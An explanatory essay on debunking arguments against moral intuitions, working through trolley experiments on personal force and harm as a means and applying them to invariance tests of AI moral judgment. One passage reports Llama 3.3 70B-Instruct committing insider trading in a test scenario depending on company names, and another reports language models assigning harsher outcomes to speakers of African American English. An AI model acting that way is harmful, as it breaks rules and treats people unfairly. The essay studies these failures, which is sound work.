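# Debunking arguments against intuitions that a feature is morally relevant

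## What is a debunking argument, and why would a test of AI judgment need one?

In moral philosophy, a debunking argument tries to remove the support for a moral belief by explaining what caused it. A well-known target is people's reactions to two imaginary dilemmas, the switch case and the footbridge case.

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on a railway track. A bystander can flip a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a large man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push the man in front of it, killing him. Both actions kill one person and save five, yet many people who would flip the switch are reluctant to push the man.

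The share of people who would sacrifice one person depends on who is answering. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website built mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars, responded to both cases. Averaged over countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The 51% may well be too high for people in general, because the respondents were volunteers, and of the roughly 20,000 who also answered questions about themselves, 75% were men and 75% were younger than 32. The gap between the two cases is better established. It ran in the same direction in all 42 countries, and earlier, smaller studies had found it in at least 30.

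The cases differ in two ways that might explain the gap. In the footbridge case, the man's death is a means because his body stops the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect that the bystander foresees but doesn't need. Pushing also takes personal force, meaning force on the victim that comes directly from the bystander's own muscles. Since both differences are present at once, we can't tell from the 30-point gap how much each contributes, though other experiments vary personal force by itself.

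Most people do not seem to reason their way to the feeling that pushing is worse. A moral judgment like this, which comes to mind quickly, with confidence, and without conscious reasoning, is a moral intuition. Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy*, they often treat claims about what "we would judge" in some case as evidence for or against a theory.

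A consequentialist judgment favours the act with the best overall outcome, which here is pushing. A deontological judgment favours a rule, right or duty even when breaking it would have a better outcome, and here it usually forbids pushing. Researchers often label judgments by the answer alone. For instance, *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents' Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* classifies a "yes" to pushing as utilitarian (utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory) and a "no" as deontological. This method is rough, because someone might approve of pushing because he doesn't much care what happens to the large man, and his answer would still count as utilitarian.

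In a case like this, the two sides disagree about which features are morally relevant. A morally relevant feature can by itself make a difference to what is right, wrong or blameworthy. The number of people on the track is morally relevant if anything is, and the colour of the trolley isn't. Personal force is in dispute. People react to it, but it is hard to say why it should matter whether someone makes the man fall by shoving him or by opening a trapdoor under him.

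### The form of the argument

Debunking arguments are not special to ethics. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds them in disputes about colour, religion, mathematics and time, among many others. What they share is a step from a claim about what does or doesn't explain a belief to a low opinion of the belief. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives a version that fits moral intuitions well:

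1. *Causal premise.* Some process X explains why a person believes that p.
2. *Epistemic premise.* X does not track the truth about p. (Kahane's phrase for such a process is "off track".)
3. *Conclusion.* The person's belief that p is unjustified.

In the purest example, someone decides what to believe by tossing a coin. Once she notices that she did this, she isn't justified in keeping the belief. Most off-track influences are less random. Kahane also describes a doting mother who finds whatever her son does admirable and would do so even if he did the opposite, so nobody can learn anything about him from her admiration.

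A debunking argument needs both premises, because every belief has a cause, and finding the cause doesn't by itself undermine the belief. One theory is that Karl Marx had an agonizing skin disease, said to cause self-loathing, and that his views on alienation came from it. Even if that's true, he could still be right about alienation, and the way to find out is to look at the reasons he gave. The disease may only have drawn his attention to something he had independent reason to believe. So the causal premise has to claim that the off-track process explains the belief in a way that rules out any contribution from a process that tracks the truth. If the off-track process explains only part of the belief, the conclusion should be only that the belief loses some of its support.

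Kahane argues that the origins of moral beliefs matter because people often run out of reasons to examine. Someone asked why pain is bad will quite soon be able to say only that it seems bad. The belief then rests entirely on that intuition, and if an off-track process produced the intuition, nothing else supports the belief.

In the footbridge case, the causal premise comes from the psychologist Joshua Greene. He suggested that people recoil from pushing because "up close and personal" violence has been around for a very long time and evolution selected a strong negative response to it, whereas indirect ways of killing are too recent to set off that response. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer then argued that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. If both are right, the feeling that pushing is worse is no reason to think that it is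 worse. Both premises are open to attack. Kahane thinks that nobody has come close to filling in the empirical details of the evolutionary story, and Singer's claim is itself a moral judgment.

### Undercutting and rebutting

In an example from John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat*, a table looks red to someone, who then notices that a red lamp is shining on it. A white table would also look red under that lamp, so the table's appearance no longer gives her a reason to believe it is red. It doesn't give her a reason to believe the table isn't red, either. Kelp points out in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat* that a red table can also stand under a red lamp, and the question of its colour "remains entirely open".

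Now suppose there is no lamp, but the carpenter says that he painted the table white and that its apparent colour must come from the sunset. His testimony is rebutting evidence, which is evidence that the belief is false. The lamp was undercutting evidence, which removes some or all of the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, counts even a partial reduction in support as defeat, so a dim lamp could slightly undercut the belief.

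Debunking arguments supply undercutting evidence. Kahane argues that they can show that someone isn't justified in believing that p, but on their own they don't show that p is false or justify belief in not-p. At most, not-p becomes somewhat more plausible relative to p. So even if Greene and Singer are right, pushing might still be worse than flipping the switch, and anyone who claims that it isn't needs a further argument. This matters for people who design tests, because to list a feature as irrelevant is to assert that it doesn't matter.

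### How an invariance test works

One easy way to check a language model is to change something in the input that should make no difference and see whether the output changes. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed this idea from software engineering and called it an invariance test in *Beyond Accuracy*. They tried it on commercial programs that rate text as positive or negative. In one test they swapped place names, such as Cuba for Canada, in tweets sent to airlines, and Google's program failed 20.8% of the time.

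A directional test, by contrast, changes a feature that should matter and specifies in advance which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. When negative phrases like this were added, Google's program got it wrong in 34.6% of cases. A large part of the appeal of both kinds of test is that they don't need an answer key, because the tester only compares the model's answers with each other.

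The method carries over to moral judgment. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes a paper in *Nature* by the philosopher Joshua May, researchers from Google DeepMind and others, and illustrates it with lies to a spouse. A lie is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. So a designer could write this pair:

- On Monday, a man tells his wife that he is working late. In fact he is out gambling.
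- On Tuesday, a man tells his wife that he is working late. In fact he is out gambling.

If J(a) and J(b) are the AI's ratings of how wrong the lie is in cases a and b, the test requires J(a) = J(b). Since language models don't always answer the same question the same way, in practice the designer runs each case many times and checks whether the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain. If the man in case b is instead out arranging his wife's surprise party, the right test is directional, and J(b) should be lower than J(a).

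Models do fail tests about as plain as the Monday one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a scenario in which the AI has a chance to commit insider trading. Llama 3.3 70B-Instruct broke the rule in 0% of runs when the company had certain names and in 88.7% when it had others.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to the features that models pick out in a case. They note that a model could score as perfectly invariant by producing generic, template-like content every time, while showing no moral sensitivity. They also require that the changes preserve the morally relevant structure of the case. Somebody has to decide what that structure is without an answer key, because the test is meant to work without one.

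### Two ways to get the list wrong

An invariance test therefore depends on a correct list of irrelevant features. The day of the week can safely go on that list, but if a designer includes a feature that does matter, the test penalises sound judgment.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) tests whether models recognise real differences between groups. One question describes a clothing store that forbids its employees to wear anything on their heads, and asks which it might refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. An invariance test that treated religious dress as irrelevant would swap the hijab for the cap and count the correct pair of answers as an error because they differ.

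There is evidence for this worry. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and judged that 32 of them rest on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. Two models that scored 0.95 or better on popular benchmarks seldom scored above 0.75 on questions where the right answer sometimes depends on the group. Instructing models to be unbiased mostly made their answers worse. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in some occupation would answer, after such an instruction, that neither men nor women were.

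*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) compares two sentences that differ by one word, "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People on internet forums often use the first as an insult but not the second, so a filter for toxic comments should score them differently. Requiring equal scores can hurt the people the testers want to protect.

The opposite mistake is to leave out a feature that doesn't matter. No item then varies that feature, so the test misses bias that works through it. A designer who is worried about racism will presumably list race, but she may not think to list dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that language models of the time produced fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when asked about them explicitly. But the same models were more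 likely to suggest a less prestigious job, a criminal conviction or a death sentence for speakers of African American English.

Later work has confirmed the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard American English. The models rated the tweets in African American English lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, which suggests that bias does not always depend on a cue being unnamed. Even a complete list of cues may not be enough, because, as Abdullah and Orji (2026) argue in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, audits of generated text alone miss associations that show up only in a model's internal probabilities.

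Some features are hard to classify as morally relevant or irrelevant. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) found that verdicts on 37.9% of everyday dilemmas held under superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. The underlying conflict is the same, but one party's account of a quarrel is different evidence from an outsider's, so a flip is not obviously a mistake.

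### What people say and what moves them

A natural source for the list is the public, since it's not clear why a designer's own moral opinions should settle the matter. But a survey can measure either stated relevance or revealed sensitivity. Stated relevance is what people say when a researcher asks them whether a feature matters, as in "Is it worse to push the man than to drop him through a trapdoor?" Revealed sensitivity is how far people's verdicts change when only that feature changes. To measure it, the researcher gives a random half of the respondents the push and the other half the trapdoor, asks everyone how wrong the act was, and compares the averages, so respondents don't need to know which feature is being tested.

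These can differ because people aren't very good at knowing what drives their own verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Chandra Sripada's view that people can readily tell whether they have an intuition but not why they have it. It also describes a school of thought that compares morality to grammar. Native speakers follow rules they cannot state, and people making moral judgments may do the same with, say, the distinction between means and side effect. Such a person would show revealed sensitivity to the distinction but might not recognise it if a researcher described it in the abstract.

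Stated answers can also mislead, because respondents may adjust them to avoid an unwanted implication or to say what they think the experimenter wants to hear. This probably matters for dialect. Few people would tell a pollster that a tenant's way of speaking bears on whether he should get the flat, yet, as Abdullah and Orji note, researchers have long documented housing discrimination among humans. A designer who relied only on revealed sensitivity would treat dialect as a relevant feature and so write that prejudice into the test.

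Real data can fall in between. Awad and colleagues asked only for verdicts, as a test of revealed sensitivity would, but each respondent saw all the cases in a row, so anyone who cared about consistency could compare them and adjust their answers.

Labeling a pair of cases can be hard even when the two measures agree. Suppose a clear majority says it is worse to push a man to his death than to drop him through a trapdoor, and their verdicts on the separate cases bear this out. Suppose also that a decent explanation traces their answer to a reflex against shoving people, which they would have whether or not shoving mattered morally. If the test designer labels the difference irrelevant, the test will mark any AI system that agrees with the public as wrong. If she labels it relevant, she may be building a reflex into the standard. If she discards the pair, nobody learns how the system handles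 it. The explanation, if correct, undercuts the majority's answer without showing that it is false, so she has to decide whether that is enough to overrule them.

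## Which features move people's verdicts in sacrificial dilemmas?

Pushing the man off the footbridge, unlike flipping the switch, uses him as a means and requires personal force. It also requires standing close to him and touching him, either of which might put people off. To find out which features matter to people, psychologists measure revealed sensitivity by comparing verdicts on versions of the dilemma that differ in one feature at a time.

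Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, ran the best-known experiments of this kind. At the time, some researchers thought people object to harm as a means. Others thought people object to harm that is direct or personal, but disagreed about what "direct" meant. Greene and colleagues proposed that people object to personal force, which they define narrowly. Pushing someone with a rigid object counts, but shooting him doesn't, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does releasing a lever to drop a weight on him, because gravity moves the weight.

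### Standing close, touching and pushing

For Experiment 1a, the researchers recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them $3 each. Each of four groups read a footbridge case in which the large man is a workman with a heavy backpack and the bystander is called Joe. Joe has no obvious alternative, because he is too light to stop the trolley himself and there is no time to take the backpack off. Respondents judged whether Joe's act was morally acceptable, yes or no, and also rated it on a nine-point scale.

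The versions differed only in how Joe sends the man onto the track. The table below shows the share of people who approved in each of the four versions. The percentages come from a later book by Greene, summarised in the Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *Advanced Trolleyology and the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2014).

| Version | What Joe does | Close to the man | Touches him | Personal force | Approval |
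|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard footbridge | Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
| Footbridge pole | Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 33% |
| Footbridge switch | Opens a trapdoor with a switch on the bridge | Yes | No | No | 59% |
| Remote footbridge | Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

Each row differs from the one above it in a single feature. Having Joe push with a pole instead of his hands removes the touching but keeps the push, and it made no significant difference to the ratings (p = .23, where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect). Replacing the pole with a trapdoor raised the ratings significantly (p = .006), by 0.40 standard deviations on average (d = 0.40). Moving the switch away from the bridge made no significant difference (p = .74). Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*,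 reprints the paper with the average ratings on the nine-point scale, which were 3.89 and 4.15 for the two pushing versions and 5.02 and 5.14 for the two trapdoor versions.

Only 72 people read the pole version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of touching, even though the result was non-significant. (Greene and colleagues report 620 subjects, but the four groups add up to 468.) Still, approval rises by only 2 points between the hands and the pole and by 26 between the pole and the trapdoor, so if touching matters, it probably matters far less than pushing. Cushman, Young and Hauser had earlier reported that people judge harm more harshly when it involves physical contact. Greene and colleagues think that this was an effect of personal force, since pushing someone by hand involves both contact and personal force.

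Experiment 1b used a different story to check that the result wasn't peculiar to trolleys. Someone in a speedboat can save five drowning swimmers only by lightening the boat, which means getting rid of a passenger who can't swim. Ninety-one volunteers recruited online rated the act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Ratings averaged 2.28 for pushing the passenger by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so hard that he tumbles off the back. The difference between the oar and the acceleration was significant (p = .02, d = 0.69), but its true size is uncertain because only about 30 people rated each version. Even accelerating averaged below "permissible", so in this story personal force made an act that people already disliked look worse.

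### Doubts that the plan would work

A respondent who doesn't care about personal force may still reject pushing because he doubts that a man with a backpack can stop a trolley, or because he expects the man to fight back. He then expects pushing to lead to six deaths instead of one, which is a good consequentialist reason to reject it.

The instructions asked people to suspend disbelief, and Greene and colleagues excluded 31 of the 664 participants because they said they couldn't or wouldn't, plus 10 who found the task confusing. But someone can try to accept the story and still unknowingly judge by what would really happen, which the researchers call unconscious realism. To control for it, they asked everyone, after the verdict, to estimate the probabilities that Joe's act would turn out as the story says, worse, or better. They then included these estimates in the statistical model along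 with the version of the dilemma, in effect comparing people who read different versions but had similar expectations. Personal force still made a difference after this adjustment.

Verdicts also varied with people's expectations. In Experiment 1a, people who thought a worse outcome was more likely rated the act as less acceptable (p = .02). The link was much stronger in Experiment 2a, described below (p < .0001).

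This control is imperfect. The estimates came after the verdict, so people may have given pessimistic ones to justify it. If so, adjusting for the estimates would probably understate the effect of personal force. On the other hand, three rough percentages are a noisy measure of what someone expects, so the adjustment could have missed some unconscious realism. All four footbridge versions need the same man to stop the same trolley, so doubts about whether he would stop it can't explain why people prefer a trapdoor to a pole, though doubts about whether he would resist the pole could.

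### When the death is a side effect

In every version so far, the harm is a means to saving the five. Experiment 2a added cases in which it is a side effect. Each of 366 people read one of these:

- *Loop.* Joe can divert the trolley onto a side track that curves back to the main track before it reaches the five. One man is on the side track, and only his body keeps the trolley from coming round and killing them. His death is a means, without personal force.
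- *Loop weight.* The track is the same, but a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley. His death is a side effect, without personal force.
- *Obstacle collide.* Joe has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch in time. A man is in the way, and Joe will knock him off the bridge as he runs. His death is a side effect, with personal force.
- *Obstacle push.* The bridge is the same, but Joe has to push the man out of the way. The researchers count this as harm as a means, with personal force.

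Obstacle push averaged 4.98 on the nine-point scale. The other three averaged between 5.85 and 6.25 and did not differ significantly from one another. So people found it about as acceptable to knock a man off a bridge by running into him as to turn a trolley onto him, even though the collision involves contact and personal force. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the presence of another (p = .006). It is modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings that the rest of the model leaves unexplained, so most of the disagreement between individuals comes from something else.

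Greene and colleagues also report that personal force had no overall effect across the four cases, but their F statistic of 4.85 would give a p of about .03, not the .29 printed beside it. One of the two numbers must be a misprint, but the interaction doesn't depend on it.

Experiment 2b looked for the same pattern in older data, the ratings that Cushman, Young and Hauser had collected for 19 dilemmas. The averages were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more permissible:

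| | Side effect | Means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

The dilemmas with both features (bottom right cell) have an average rating of 2.92, nearly a full point lower than if the two effects simply added up. Personal force raises the side-effect rating by 4.53 − 4.25 = 0.28, and adding this to 3.58, the rating with only the other feature, gives 3.86. People therefore judged the combination to be worse than the separate effects would predict (p = .04 for the interaction), although only three of the 19 dilemmas had both features.

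The results of Experiments 2a and 2b differ on one point. In the older data used in 2b, people objected to harm as a means even without personal force (3.58 against 4.25, p = .02), but in 2a they rated loop and loop weight about the same. Hauser, Mikhail and others had earlier found a difference between these two cases. Greene and colleagues attribute it to wording, because the earlier loop story called the man on the track a "heavy object" and the loop weight story did not. That is plausible, but 2a had only 152 and 74 people in these groups, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

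A more awkward problem is how to classify obstacle push. Joe needs the man out of the way but doesn't need him to be hurt, since Joe could still reach the switch if the man landed safely on a ledge. Greene and colleagues admit this and note that someone could say something similar about the original footbridge case, where Joe strictly needs only the man's body to stop the trolley and merely foresees the harm. Whether a harm counts as a means seems to depend on how finely one describes the act. Someone who counted the harm in obstacle push as a side effect would conclude from the same ratings that a deliberate push looks worse to people than a foreseen collision, whether or not the harm is a means.

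### What the theory does not explain

These experiments help explain the gap between the switch and footbridge cases. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, 87% of people approved of flipping the switch and 31% approved of pushing the man, a gap of 56 points. When the man was instead dropped through a trapdoor, 59% or 63% approved, depending on the version. So removing personal force closes about half the gap.

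Some further cases are evidence against the natural guess that the other half comes from using the man as a means. Loop got 81% approval, even though the man's body stops the trolley. In collision alarm, one trolley is about to kill five people, and a second trolley on a separate track threatens nobody. Joe can divert the second trolley onto a side track, where it will hit a man and set off an alarm that shuts down the first. As with the trapdoor, the collision is a means and there is no personal force, yet more than 85% approved.

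Greene concedes that the theory can't explain this. He calls it an approximate solution and lists results it leaves unexplained. For example, people accept the sacrifice in the loop and collision alarm cases more readily than in either trapdoor version. They also accept obstacle push more readily than pushing the man by hand or with a pole, though the researchers classify all three as combining personal force with harm as a means.

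The 2009 paper offered guesses about both cases. Opening the trapdoor drops the man onto the tracks, which people may count as an additional deliberate harm. In obstacle push, Joe shoves the man but doesn't use him for anything. If these guesses are right, dropping someone and using someone also affect people's verdicts, and the experiments don't isolate either feature.

Greene also lists results from outside the trolley cases. People react badly to firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger is nothing like pushing. They also think less badly of some nonviolent harms when these are indirect and a side effect. Such harms include damaging property, moving patients down a priority list for treatment, and unfairly raising the price of a cancer drug. Still, in 2016 he knew of no theory that fitted the data better.

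### The replication in 45 countries

These findings came from fairly small samples, mostly of Americans. Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments with 140 laboratories in 45 countries, and 27,502 people completed the survey in their native languages. A journal had accepted the plan before data collection began, which made it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results. The researchers sorted the countries into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters, using a classification from earlier work on moral preferences.

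Their first study compared the pole case with the case where a switch on the bridge opens a trapdoor. Their second study tested the interaction between personal force and harm as a means. It kept the loop and obstacle collide cases, but replaced loop weight with the ordinary switch case and obstacle push with the ordinary footbridge case, which avoids having to classify obstacle push. All participants also answered a speedboat dilemma of the same type.

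They report their results mainly as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as they are if it doesn't. Bago and colleagues counted anything above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, anything below 1/10 as strong evidence against it, and everything in between as inconclusive. These are the trolley results:

| Cluster | Effect of personal force (d) | Bayes factor for the interaction | The same, including people who knew such dilemmas |
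|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 9.4 | About 3 million |
| Western | 0.29 | About 150 billion | More than 10^30 |

Personal force had an effect in every cluster, for both trolleys and speedboats, and the effect was about as large as the original 0.40. As in the original experiments, there was no evidence that touching mattered. The interaction is less certain. It is very well supported in the Western cluster, but the Bayes factor of 0.6 in the Eastern cluster is almost no evidence for or against it. That analysis included only 323 people and the Southern one 690, both far short of the planned sample. The Southern result just missed the threshold of 10. The paper's conclusion counts the Southern cluster as a successful replication, but that holds only for trolleys, and only if people who already knew such dilemmas are included.

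The samples were so small because the main analysis excluded 80.6% of the participants. More than half of all participants had said they were familiar with dilemmas of this sort. Others failed attention checks, were confused, had technical problems or weren't native speakers. Although the remaining fifth could have been unusual, the exclusions don't seem to have produced the result. Bago and colleagues reran everything without exclusions and again found strong evidence for the effect of personal force in all three clusters. The Eastern interaction for trolleys also became strong. The researchers had expected people who knew the dilemmas to dilute the interaction, but if anything they made it larger.

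For the speedboat dilemmas, the evidence for the interaction was inconclusive outside the Western cluster, whichever participants were included. The interaction may be weaker there, or Eastern participants may just have had more trouble following the story, which was written for Americans. Among Eastern participants, 19.4% found the materials confusing, compared with 9.4% of Western participants. The researchers had also predicted a stronger interaction in collectivist countries, but their planned analyses of that were inconclusive too.

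The same data give another estimate of how much personal force contributes. In the Western cluster, ratings fell by 1.46 points between the switch case and the trapdoor case, and by a further 0.59 between the trapdoor case and the pole case. Personal force therefore accounts for about 29% of the total drop, compared with about 43% in the Southern cluster and 46% in the Eastern one. Bago and colleagues attribute the difference between the switch and trapdoor cases to intention, by which they mean whether the harm is a means or a side effect. But the trapdoor case also involves dropping a man from a bridge, so that difference probably includes whatever makes people rate the trapdoor case lower than the loop case.

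The participants were mostly young, educated people with internet access, and no small-scale societies took part, which limits how far these results generalise. A single rating scale also can't show whether personal force makes people care more about the rule against killing or less about saving the five.

### Loop around the world

The 42-country study by Awad and colleagues also included a loop case, which helps separate the two features. On average, 81% of people would sacrifice the man in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case, and every country showed the same order. Neither switch nor loop involves personal force, so the 9-point difference between them roughly measures how much people mind harm as a means by itself. This difference suggests that Experiment 2a was too small to detect a real but weak effect. The man is a means in both loop and footbridge,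 so the 21-point difference between them reflects personal force and anything else special about throwing someone off a bridge.

The switch–loop difference was about the same size in the countries with the largest samples. The loop–footbridge difference varied more, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign that culture strongly influences responses to the footbridge case.

People were also more willing to sacrifice anyone at all in countries with higher relational mobility, where it is easier to form new relationships and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for the switch case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, and that this matters more where friends are hard to replace. Other explanations of this correlation between countries are possible. If this one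 is right, people's verdicts depend partly on how a verdict would make them look, which isn't a feature of the dilemma.

### Who is making the mistake?

These numbers don't show whether personal force is morally relevant. When 63% of one group approve of the trapdoor and 31% of a similar group approve of pushing, the way of killing must change the verdicts of roughly a third of people or more. If it makes no moral difference, some people are mistaken. They could be the people who reject pushing, because they overreact to a shove, or the people who accept the trapdoor, because a killing alarms them too little when nobody touches the victim. It could also be that pushing really is worse and nobody is mistaken. The percentages fit all three possibilities equally well, and surveying another 27,000 people would only measure the gap more precisely.

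Greene remarks that people don't ordinarily regard personal force as morally relevant. That is a claim about what people would say is relevant, but these experiments measured what affects their verdicts.

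## Does sensitivity to an irrelevant feature discredit a verdict?

One debunking argument combines Greene's remark that people don't ordinarily regard personal force as morally relevant with the experimental finding that it changes their verdicts anyway. If both are true, the verdicts depend partly on something that people themselves think shouldn't matter, which seems to be a reason to trust those verdicts less.

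Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, called this the argument from morally irrelevant factors. Berker is a philosopher and a critic of Greene, but before attacking the argument he wrote out what he took to be the best version of it:

1. *Sensitivity premise.* The emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal.
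2. *Irrelevance premise.* Whatever makes a dilemma personal rather than impersonal is morally irrelevant.
3. *First conclusion.* So the emotional processes behind deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant.
4. *Second conclusion.* So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

A "personal" dilemma is roughly one in which the agent harms someone up close, as in the footbridge case. An intuition with no normative force is no evidence about what is right or wrong.

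### From "no force" to "somewhat unreliable"

The first conclusion follows from the premises, but the second doesn't follow from the first. A thermometer hanging in the sun reads a few degrees too high every afternoon, so it responds to something other than air temperature, but its readings still distinguish January from July. An intuition could likewise respond both to personal force and to features that matter, and still provide some evidence. The last step also assumes that consequentialist intuitions don't have a similar fault, although neither premise mentions them.

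Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, disagree and call the argument valid. Their wording leaves out the comparison with consequentialist intuitions, which removes one of the two gaps. The other remains, because the argument still needs a premise saying that an intuition has no force at all if it responds to something irrelevant. They reject the argument anyway, because they think its sensitivity premise is too broad to be true.

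Greene replied to Berker in a set of notes for a small meeting, which he asked readers to treat as work in progress. In Greene (2010), *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, he accepts Berker's reconstruction as broadly fair but finds the last line too strong. He would say only that the evidence casts doubt on the reliability of deontological judgments without doing the same for consequentialist ones. Further on he builds a more modest argument on the 2009 experiments:

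1. Whether an act involves personal force strongly influences people's verdicts on trolley cases.
2. Whether such an act involves personal force is irrelevant to whether it is acceptable.
3. So something morally irrelevant strongly influences people's verdicts on trolley cases, which makes those verdicts at least somewhat unreliable.

The claim about influence follows directly, but the claim about unreliability needs one more step. If two cases differ only in an irrelevant feature, the right answer must be the same for both, so when people answer them differently, some of the answers are wrong.

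The footbridge experiment gives an idea of how many verdicts are mistaken. Among people who read that Joe pushes the man with a pole, 33% approved, and among those who read that he opens a trapdoor from the bridge, 59% did. Suppose that the two acts are morally alike and that "Is it acceptable?" has one right answer. If the answer is yes, 67% of the first group and 41% of the second are wrong. If it is no, 33% and 59% are wrong. Either way, about half of the verdicts are mistaken. But most of this error needn't come from personal force, because people who read the same version also disagree with each other. The 26-point gap by itself implies only that at least 13% of the verdicts, averaged over the two groups, are wrong. "Somewhat unreliable" seems about right for an error rate of that size.

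Dale and Gawronski accept the modest argument as valid and sound but think it is not very informative. It doesn't imply that pushing the man is acceptable, and it leaves other influences on the verdicts untouched. In the 45-country replication, personal force accounted for between 29% and 46% of the drop in ratings from the switch case to the pole case, so discounting its influence entirely would still leave more than half of the drop to explain. Greene concedes that people also respond to the distinction between means and side effect, which many ethicists consider highly relevant. But he answers that this distinction can't explain why people prefer a trapdoor to a pole, since the man is a means in both cases, and concludes that something is still going wrong.

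### Where does the irrelevance premise come from?

No experiment shows that personal force is morally irrelevant. Berker points out that this premise is a moral intuition, which a philosopher reaches "from the armchair". He thinks the argument rests entirely on this intuition and another armchair judgment, that the cases which elicit deontological verdicts are the personal ones. The argument is just as plausible without the word "emotional" in its premises, so it doesn't need the brain scans that made Greene's research famous. It would also be just as plausible if a single mental faculty produced both deontological and consequentialist intuitions, or if those intuitions had a different evolutionary history. On Berker's view, anyone who wants to draw moral conclusions from the neuroscience faces a dilemma. They can appeal to an intuition about which features matter, which makes the neuroscience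 unnecessary, or they can use the neuroscience and rely on a bad inference, such as that emotions are untrustworthy.

Berker does not believe that it matters morally whether one harms someone with bare hands or from a distance, and he thinks no reasonable philosopher does. But he doubts that deontological judgments really respond to so crude a distinction. Greene's first definition of personal dilemmas, in 2001, asked roughly whether the agent starts a new threat that does serious bodily harm to a particular person. When Greene and Singer considered whether the difference mattered, however, they asked about violence that is "up close and personal". Closeness is much easier to dismiss as irrelevant than the difference between starting a new threat to someone and redirecting an old one. Berker calls this switch "a sort of shell game", and he suspects that once we identify the features to which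 people really respond, those features may well turn out to matter.

Berker also gives counterexamples to the 2001 definition. In one, five people are on a wheeled platform in the path of a trolley, and someone can push the platform clear, but it will then roll down a hill and crush a bystander. Berker expects most people to accept pushing it, although the act creates a new threat to the bystander. Greene had already admitted that the definition was wrong, and personal force replaced it.

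Berker doubts the replacement too. He asks whether people would object just as strongly if Joe got the man off the footbridge by waving a knife at him, threatening his family, or tricking him into stepping backwards. Greene says that these are not counterexamples, and he seems to be right. If people did object just as strongly, that would show that they mind something besides personal force, but they could still mind personal force as well. Berker also objects that respondents may have doubted that the plan would work. Greene answers that controlling for their expectations shrank the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about 10%.

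On the main charge, Greene agrees that his argument depends on a moral premise which no experiment supports. He denies that the science therefore does no work, and gives an example:

- Research shows that the race of the defendant affects the decisions of juries in capital cases.
- Juries ought to regard the defendant's race as irrelevant.
- So juries in capital cases make at least some unfair decisions.

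The second premise is a moral claim that rests on the intuitions of the people who accept it. But the conclusion also depends on the first premise, so it would be odd to call the research that established it useless.

T. M. Scanlon objected that this example challenges nobody's values, since everyone in the discussion already opposes racism and the research merely shows where it occurs. Greene replies that it would challenge someone who was sure that the upstanding citizens of his state could never reach a racist verdict. That reply seems weak, because such a person is mistaken about how juries behave, which is a matter of fact. Greene's better answer is the taboo on incest, where he thinks science can unsettle a moral conviction itself.

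The jury example shows that an argument can need both a moral premise and an experiment. The strength of the argument then depends on how secure the moral premise is, and the premise about race is more secure than the one about personal force. People can say why a defendant's race shouldn't count: it has no bearing on whether he did it or on how bad it was. The case against personal force is mostly that nobody can think why it should count. Greene says that "nearly all of us" share the intuition that it doesn't, whether we lean towards consequentialism or not. That may well be true as a claim about what people would say if asked, but he cites no survey.

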